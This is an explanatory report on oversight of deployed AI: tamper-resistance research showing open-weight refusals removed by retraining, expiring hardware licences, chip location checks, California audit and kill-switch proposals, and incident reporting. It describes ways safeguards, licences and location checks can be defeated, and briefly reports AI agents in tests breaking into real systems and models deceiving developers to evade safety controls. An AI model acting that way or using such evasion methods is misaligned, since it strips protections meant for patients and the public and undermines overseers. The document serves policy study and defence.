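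Nobody can withhold a key to an open-weight model, but the machine running it may still need data or connections that somebody else controls. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), attested model services let a client verify the software before releasing a prompt. Similarly, the hospital's records system could refuse to send patient data to an assistant whose software measurement hasn't been approved. This would stop a careless pharmacy administrator, but not the hospital's management, who control both systems. A national prescription service that refused orders from unapproved assistants would be harder for the hospital to get around.

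Withholding something valuable also makes errors more harmful. If an overnight update produces an unlisted measurement, pharmacists may be unable to look up a dose the next morning. The supplier could let the machine return to the last approved version, or let it run without a successful check for a limited time. If a site loses its connection for two days at a time, that limit would have to be at least two days, and an altered assistant could also run for that long.

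## Can safeguards be made hard to remove, or permission to run made to expire?

The developer of an open-weight model has no key to withhold, so it can only try to build in safeguards that are hard to remove, a property called tamper resistance. So far this works poorly. In a broad comparison published in 2026, every model, including the specially protected ones, gave harmful answers after tampering. Expiring permission to run could work better for models that stay encrypted, but much of the hardware it needs exists only as a design.

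### Two ways to protect public weights

One approach trains a model's refusals to survive later retraining. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated retraining does less damage. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) + \mu\,H(A(\theta))$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the model does useful work, $A(\theta)$ is the model after the simulated retraining, and $H$ measures how harmful its answers then are. $\mu$ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for protection. The model is trained only against the simulated $A$, but a real person may retrain it for longer or in a different way. A large $\mu$ can also produce a model that is harmless only because it performs poorly at every task.

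The other approach leaves dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Retraining can stop such a model from refusing, but that doesn't supply facts it never learned. Someone would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it or paste it into the prompt. Legitimate users lose the same knowledge, so this approach suits subjects that few customers need, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. It would not suit the hospital's assistant, which needs information about lethal doses to warn pharmacists about them.

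### How much retraining the safeguards withstood

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, some meant to cause harm and some meant as ordinary retraining. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other research teams had released with extra protection. For each model and method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

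At least one method raised every model's score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without extra protection reached 0.88. A safeguard called TAR, which uses the simulated retraining described above, lowered this worst case by 0.12. But before any tampering, the protected model answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

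The researchers also applied seven published safeguards themselves, each to three models, and found that none withstood full-strength retraining while keeping the model useful. Some of these safeguards were designed to resist weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried a milder test, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. With tuned settings, a safeguard called Booster lowered the harm score after this milder retraining from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. After full-strength retraining, models with the tuned safeguards still had harm scores of 0.82 or more.

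Earlier papers made much larger claims. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps. When other teams tested the safeguards, the best withstood only several hundred. A company that retrains a model by going through 10,000 documents three times, in batches of 32, takes about 940 steps. This is a loose comparison because harmless documents usually damage safeguards less per step than harmful ones.

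Tamper resistance may still help when retraining weakens safeguards by accident. After ordinary retraining on harmless data, one of the protected models had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected version. That reduction would help the hospital's engineers on day 120, though they would still need to test the retrained model. The same safeguard made almost no difference against retraining intended to undo it.

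Most of the models were small, with up to eight billion weights. The researchers briefly tested two larger ones and found them about as easy to alter. The score of a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93 after retraining on 64 harmful examples. The study covers only safeguards based on refusal, so it doesn't show how well a model resists alteration if its developer left dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But the evidence on refusals is fairly one-sided, and a regulator who approves an open-weight model should assume that anyone who wants to can remove its refusals.

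### Permission that runs out

With an expiring licence, the machine stops unless somebody renews its permission to run, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model resisting anything. Sending the machine a message to stop would be much less reliable, because the owner could block it by disconnecting the network. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore consider refusing renewal the only reliable form of remote off-switch in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Revoking a legal licence doesn't stop the software if the customer ignores the notice, even where the supplier has to revoke it within 96 hours, as in California.

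*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a detailed design for AI chips in which thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control an essential part of the chip's work.

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its part of the chip.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
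3. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The random number, like the challenge in remote attestation, prevents the owner from reusing an old licence or one issued for another chip. The chip checks licences with a public key, which can't create them, so it contains no secret key for a thief to extract.

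An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. But Petrie mainly wants to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips at a time. A customer who painstakingly unlocked one server would defeat the licence for that server, and a hospital might have only one.

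The allowance also counts operations, so it doesn't expire on a set date. If the authoriser grants enough for a day at full load, a machine that is busy a tenth of the time can run for ten days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other quantities that a chip could meter, including elapsed time, energy and the amount of data it moves. Elapsed time best fits a rule such as "check the filter every week", but it requires a clock that the owner can't turn back.

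Some of the technology this would need is already on the market. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, and many computers will not start unless their firmware (built-in software) has a valid signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update might add expiring licences to AI chips already in use. These licences would very probably not stop a state that wanted to break them, but security cameras could reveal physical tampering.

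### Making renewal depend on the safeguards

A licensed chip will run an altered model as well as the approved one, so the authoriser would need evidence about the software, as well as control over the chip, to make sure a hospital's filter stays on. Proposals for chip licences come mostly from people who want governments to be able to limit or halt the training of very powerful models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, treats the licence as a way to pause training.

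Petrie and colleagues propose a system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, that could make safeguards hard to remove and permission to run expire. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip must pass through this processor, which can sign statements about what the chip has done and block work that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip.

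For the hospital's local copy, the supplier could use such a device as follows:

1. It encrypts the weights so that only the hospital's device can decrypt them.
2. It signs a rule naming the approved weights, filter, fixed instructions and permissions, together with an end date.
3. The guarantee processor compares the software with the rule and runs the model only if everything matches.
4. Before the end date, the device sends a signed statement that these safeguards were in place throughout.
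5. The supplier or regulator checks the statement and signs a new rule. Without one, the model stops, or the device falls back to a limited set of permitted uses.

Withholding the key would alone prevent the retraining on day 120. The guarantee processor would also stop the assistant when the administrator switched off the filter on day 40. The supplier could use the renewal to make the hospital install a security fix, which a customer can otherwise put off for years. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update about every three months.

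If the device only reported changes and didn't block them, a change could go unnoticed until the next renewal. If 2% of compliant systems changed each month, the invented rate used earlier, systems would be out of compliance about 2.9% of the time with renewal every three months and about 0.03% of the time with daily renewal. Both figures assume that the statement covers every part that might change. Like attestation, though, it can't cover what people do outside the device.

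| Part | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paid licences that unlock functions of a processor | On sale |
| Graphics processors with a protected mode and signed statements | On sale |
| Safety tests that keep both the model and the questions secret | Prototypes |
| Location checks based on response times | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 |
| Expiring licences on current AI chips | Proposed |
| Thousands of security blocks in one chip | Proposed |
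| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Proposed |
| Renewal that depends on named safeguards | Proposed |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their system is feasible, but expect strong physical security and the necessary software to take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras. James Petrie contributed to three of the proposals described here, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. There is not yet a working device that outsiders have tried to break.

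### Chips that report their location

The United States is closer to requiring checks on a chip's location than on its safeguards. American export rules bar the most advanced AI chips from China, but smugglers buy them through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to reveal this smuggling.

One way to check a location is to time a chip's answers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server sends a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark is at most

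$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five thousandths of a second is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Real networks are slower than light, so a regulator who estimates distances from typical internet delays gets a closer figure, but a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could mislead that estimate. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an owner who extracts the chip's secret key could have another machine answer from the permitted place.

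The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a release from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which presented the bill as requiring location verification. But according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version that passed didn't force manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and let existing security practices count.

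*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it. In early December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, which Congress has done every year for half a century. The bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so a manufacturer might comply by keeping better track of its stock, without adding anything to the chip.

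Nvidia and other companies earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free and the requirement as part of a wider push on export controls. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and that the company will also inspect sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

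Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the customer's server to read data from the chips and send it to Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, it also checks signed statements from the hardware, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during audits.

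A hospital in Brussels could pass all of these location checks with every filter turned off. The checks still matter for safeguards because they would get manufacturers and customers used to chips that send information about themselves after sale. Regulators could later request other information through the same channel, which gives some people a reason to want it and others a reason to oppose it.

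### When the licence doesn't arrive

A hospital's drug-information assistant must keep working when a regulator's server is down. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and preparing other ways to deliver it, such as satellite links or a storage device that someone carries to the site. A machine without an internet connection could receive its licences the same way. But in his design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, the hospital would need a fresh licence before restarting the assistant, possibly while its network was also down. Backup power or a short emergency allowance would help, though a customer could abuse the emergency allowance by restarting the machine repeatedly.

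False alarms also cause outages. Suppose a fault wrongly stops each chip once every ten years. A hospital with eight chips would have a false stop about every 15 months, which its staff could probably manage with a spare machine. An AI developer with 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues therefore expect chip makers and users to demand that the mechanisms be very reliable before adopting them.

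Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device with an expired licence could still perform small computations, or run particular models that an authority had permanently approved with particular safeguards. The hospital would then keep the exact version that passed on day 0 and lose only the freedom to change it. This avoids most of the danger of an outage but brings back part of the original problem, because the authority could not withdraw its approval if someone later found a serious flaw in that version.

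### Who can refuse a licence

Whoever signs the licences can shut down a customer's system by refusing to renew its licence. A supplier might do this during a dispute over fees, and a government might do it to put pressure on another country. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several states to approve the rules, and applying the same rules to everyone so that no authority can single out one customer.

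Sharing the power to sign licences helps less than it first appears to. If a licence needs signatures from $k$ out of $n$ bodies, then $k$ stolen keys are enough to forge one, and $n-k+1$ refusals are enough to block one. With five bodies, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to switch a customer off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
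| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every signature protects best against theft, but it gives each body a veto over every customer. Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise if the five bodies are unlikely to act together, but five allied governments might well do so. The permanent fallback protects customers better because it works even if every body refuses to sign. However, its rules would have to be right from the start, since nobody could reliably make owners install a correction.

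Losing the keys would be as bad as misusing them, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

### What a renewal reveals

A hospital could renew its licence without sending patients' questions to anyone. The guarantee processor could check the records locally and report only that the approved filter had processed every answer that month. This would be much less intrusive than having the supplier's staff read flagged conversations, as some hosts do.

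The authoriser would still learn which devices were asking for licences and roughly how much they were used. In the original idea for flexHEGs, the devices would enforce their rules without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, at least at first. Devices can't check many safety rules automatically, and early versions would need occasional physical inspections, for which inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Customers who accept expiring licences to protect their privacy would therefore probably still lose some of it.

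### Chips already sold and weights already public

Every year that these mechanisms are delayed, manufacturers sell more chips without them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore particularly value methods that work on existing chips, even though new hardware would be harder to defeat. Encrypting a model so that only protected machines can run it keeps it off older machines until someone extracts an unencrypted copy.

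An open-weight model is public in readable form from the day it is released. A protected chip could block an altered version, but the chip's owner could run that version on an ordinary chip instead. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only models that need very large amounts of computing power, because anyone can get a few unrestricted chips. A developer has to decide before publishing the weights whether it wants to be able to withdraw permission later.

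## What would repeated inspections and audits catch?

An inspector can compare the hospital's filter settings with the record from day 0 without a special chip. But few schemes for rechecking AI systems would send anyone to the hospital. Most send an auditor to the model's developer, mainly to examine how that company works.

An audit of procedures checks whether a company has sensible rules for testing, releasing and changing its systems, and whether its staff follow them. A configuration check compares one installed system with the record of the version that passed, or tests the system again. An audit of the supplier's procedures could reveal that the supplier replaced the model on day 90 without running the tests its own rules require, but it would miss that the hospital's administrator switched off a filter on day 40, because the supplier did nothing wrong in that case.

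Auditors could visit some customers to check whether safeguards are still in place. Suppose 300 customers run a supplier's model on their own machines, and 15 have removed a safeguard. An auditor who visits ten customers at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the 15, and would have to visit more than 50 for a 95% chance. If the supplier hosts the model, the auditor could read all 300 customers' settings from the supplier's office.

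### California starts with the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to Mondaq, auditors will have to register, but designation is voluntary.

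Neither law makes a company hire an auditor. Under the text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody needs an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. A separate law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

The audits that SB 813 and AB 1405 cover assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. They mostly examine procedures, although the agency must also consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of a system "in operation". SB 813 sets no interval between audits, gives auditors no right of access and has no rule about announcing visits, so the auditor and the client settle these terms in their contract.

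Under AB 1405, the audit report must list deficiencies and remedies, describe the audit's limitations, and record whether the company followed its own safety standards. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives this report to the audited company. Verifiers also report to the agency and the legislature every year, but on their own methods, governance and funding. A company that receives a bad report could therefore ignore it and keep it private without breaking either law.

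The company may order an audit mainly because of the risk of a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

This clause covers the "development, modification, or use" of a system, so it could also help the retailer that changed the weights in its recruitment software. An audit from before the change would presumably be worth little, since the other side could point out that the auditor had examined different settings, so the retailer would have a reason to order a new audit. However, a report listing a fault the retailer never repaired could count against it.

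An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Under the final law, each prospective verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges them against criteria that draw on existing standards. Two verifiers could therefore test the same model differently, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

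Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved up some of their deadlines with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. The register's new deadline is less clear, because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives December for "key work" on the register. December also fits better with Mondaq's remark that the order moved some deadlines up by about a year, since the register was originally due by 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on that date.

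### What the November recommendations would add

The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on whether to put verifiers inside the largest AI companies and require a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. A verifier would check continually that the switch still worked.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes mandatory standards for large developers, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed verifiers would assess the developers continually, with sufficient access to their models, and give the state unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the assessments would continue through training, development and deployment. Neither article mentions placing verifiers permanently inside each company, so the report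 may not propose this.

These proposals would close the two largest gaps in the September laws by requiring large developers to undergo audits and letting the state see the results. They would still focus on developers, since Random Lengths News describes standards for AI companies, not for hospitals or retailers that buy from them.

State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate the incident.

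A host could obey such an order within minutes by refusing requests. If the model runs on customers' machines, the developer would need something like the expiring licences described earlier, or would have to ask every customer to stop. If the model is open-weight, the developer could only stop distributing the weights. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists among the recommendations a rule that developers must demonstrate they can shut their models down. That rule would be very hard to satisfy for open-weight models.

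The report also covers only catastrophic risk, which current state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The hospital's missing overdose filter is far below that level. The recommendations' coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms later. This is reasonable, since the same auditor could test for both, but somebody would have to pay for the extra work.

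None of this is binding yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledges followed several attacks in which AI agents broke into the systems of real businesses and governments during hacking tests.

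An evaluator embedded in the company could read its change log and find unannounced changes to a hosted model, which customers struggle to detect from outside. The evaluator would also see the day-90 model before the hospital did, without anyone having to announce a visit.

What evaluators can see depends on the access the company gives them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a letter calling for standards, signed by more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators. The signers want companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and let them control what they publish. An evaluator with that access might be able to check which hosted customers have switched off a filter, though customers with confidential records may object. The evaluator still would not see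 the hospital's local copy.

A pledge is also easier to withdraw than a law. If an evaluator publishes something embarrassing, the company can decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluator knows this from the start.

### Yearly audits and quarterly tests

An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for annual audits of large developers. A change made between audits can go unnoticed for months, even if the next audit examines the part that changed, and an audit of a developer would rarely examine its customers' settings.

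Customers that use AI, as well as the organisations that build it, can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate lasts three years, and auditors return at least once a year for a shorter "surveillance audit". They normally agree the date in advance, interview staff and examine a sample of records. If the hospital held a certificate and the administrator had recorded the filter change on day 40, an auditor might ask who approved it and question the decision. If the change wasn't recorded, the auditor would find it only by comparing the settings with the record. The standard focuses on management, so it doesn't guarantee that auditors would make that comparison.

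AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. It combines a yearly audit with technical tests of the agent at least every three months. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a better reason to look for faults than an auditor who earns the same fee either way. But its incentive is mainly to prevent harm it would have to pay for, and it loses nothing if an altered assistant gives bad advice and nobody sues.

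Quarterly tests of a vendor's agent may not cover every customer's version of it. If a hospital connects the agent to its own drug database and rewrites the agent's instructions, a successful test at the vendor is only indirect evidence about the hospital's version.

The 2026 research proposals from Brundage and colleagues and *R-BED* rely less on fixed dates, because a finding can also end or be reopened when something it depends on changes. For a hosted model, software could alert the auditor whenever a listed filter changed. If the model ran on the hospital's own machines, the hospital would have to report the change or install attestation. Auditors would also have to choose carefully which assumptions a finding depends on, because otherwise a supplier that updates something every week could never keep a valid finding.

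The main schemes differ in what they let a checker do and in what happens afterwards:

| Scheme | How often | Access | Notice | Who pays | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's voluntary audits | No set interval | Whatever the contract allows | As agreed | Usually the audited company | Report to the company, with remedies |
| California's November proposal | Continually | "Sufficient" access to models | Not settled | The company, though the state might choose the auditor | Findings go to the state; shutdown in an emergency |
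| Embedded evaluators | Continually | Whatever the company allows | Unnecessary | Not settled | Largely up to the company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | At least yearly | Records, staff and procedures | Usually weeks ahead | The certified organisation | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Tests at least quarterly | The agent's behaviour, and policies | Arranged with the vendor | The vendor | Correction, or loss of the certificate |

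The three changes at the hospital give a better idea of what each kind of check would find. The table assumes the hospital uses both the hosted assistant and its local copy.

| Kind of check | Hosted filter switched off (day 40) | Supplier's new model (day 90) | Local copy retrained (day 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the supplier's procedures | Only if the auditor reads customers' settings | Yes | No |
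| Evaluators embedded at the supplier | Possibly, from the supplier's logs | Yes, perhaps before release | No |
| Quarterly tests of the supplier's standard product | No | Yes, at the next test | No |
| Audit of the hospital's procedures | If the auditor samples that change | If the hospital records updates | If the auditor samples that change |
| Configuration check at the hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |

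The last row is the most useful to patients, and no scheme in the first table guarantees it.

### Reports after something goes wrong

Incident reporting needs no visits, because companies tell the authorities about their own serious failures. California has required this since January 2026 under SB 53, its law on the most advanced models. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that leads to injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

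Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Newsom's order asked the experts to consider adding such "loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). A stolen password or an attack on a website may be the best available warning that a safeguard has stopped working, even if it injures nobody.

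The November recommendations would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline begins only when the company knows about an incident, so the change helps most when the company discovers it quickly. If a fault went unnoticed for six months, about 182 days, the authorities would hear about it after 184 days instead of 197, only 7% sooner. Earlier discovery would help much more than faster reporting.

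A developer often won't know about a failure at a customer's site. SB 53's reporting duty applies to companies that train very large models, so it would not require the hospital to report a harmful answer from its altered assistant. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are better here because they will require customers to pass relevant findings to the supplier.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost less than 0.2% of revenue. The fine alone may not do much to deter a company that expects a report to delay a product or start an investigation.

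Incident reports can improve other checks even when they arrive late. If three hospitals report the same kind of wrong dose, an inspector knows which questions to test at other hospitals. The authorities could also compare reports with audit results. If an auditor regularly approves systems that fail a few months later, the cause may be poor auditing or bad luck. The state will have the power to suspend a verifier's designation.

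### Cost and fragmentation

Business groups made two main objections while California was writing its laws. The Business Software Alliance warned that audits were costly and the field was still developing, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow. Its representative argued at a hearing, according to Citizen Portal's summary, that a register without standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

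The Chamber had a good point about standards, since a customer can learn from a registration number who did an audit but little about how well it was done. The rules on audit reports and the criteria for verifiers partly address this problem. Auditors also need a wide range of skills, and California can register them much faster than anyone can train them. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety.

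The strength of the cost objection depends on who pays. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford a yearly audit, but a hospital might pay more for the audit than for the assistant. A cheaper check of a few settings against the original record would suit the hospital better. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the state's cost for the auditor programme at $5–10 million a year under the July 2025 version of the bill, although auditors' registration fees will cover some of it.

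The November report would make audits more expensive by adding a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This would tax companies for doing the right thing if audits stayed voluntary. If audits became mandatory, companies could avoid the surcharge only by choosing cheaper and perhaps less thorough ones.

California, Illinois and New York each have their own laws on advanced models, so a developer might have to show three auditors the same test results in three formats. SB 813 is meant to limit this duplication by having the agency accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq reads this as including audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but says someone would first have to compare the two sets of requirements and identify what is missing. A federal law could set one standard for the whole country. A bill called the Frontier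 Act would introduce national testing requirements, but Congress had not passed it by October 2026.

### Auditors who want to be invited back

SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the verifier, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the audited company during the audit, and from taking on a client if a financial interest would impair the auditor's objectivity. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have an incentive to keep their clients.

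A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an auditor earns a fee $F$ each year, and the client renews the contract with probability $r$. The auditor's expected future income from this client is

$$F\,(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{r}{1-r}\,F$$

If $r$, the chance that the company renews the auditor's contract each year, is 90%, the auditor can expect nine more years of fees. If a reputation for harsh reports lowers $r$ to 80%, it can expect only four. This gives the auditor a reason to soften its reports even if the company never offers a bribe or mentions the next contract.

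Auditors have described this pressure themselves. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful if they wanted companies to let them back in.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The November report suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies. This would stop companies from shopping around even if they still paid the fee.

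The best evidence that such changes work comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate results.

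Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The new audits also led factories to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, because an auditor who expects a second measurement has a reason to get the first one right. For AI, a regulator could have a second team rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests. This would be easy on a hosted model if the host kept the audited version available, and harder if the host had replaced that version.

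There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI audits. The payment-card figures are less encouraging than the Indian ones because many companies let controls lapse between annual audits. But the figures don't show what those companies would have done without audits.

Mandatory audits could also encourage companies to do the minimum. O'Shaughnessy warns that if a company orders an assessment only because the law requires it, assessors may struggle to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will test voluntarily as a show for the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The evidence from the Indian factories supports Bauer-Kahan more than O'Shaughnessy, because audits were mandatory under both systems and the factories polluted less once the auditors became more honest. But those auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the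 factories, whereas California's auditors, for now, report to the company that hired them.
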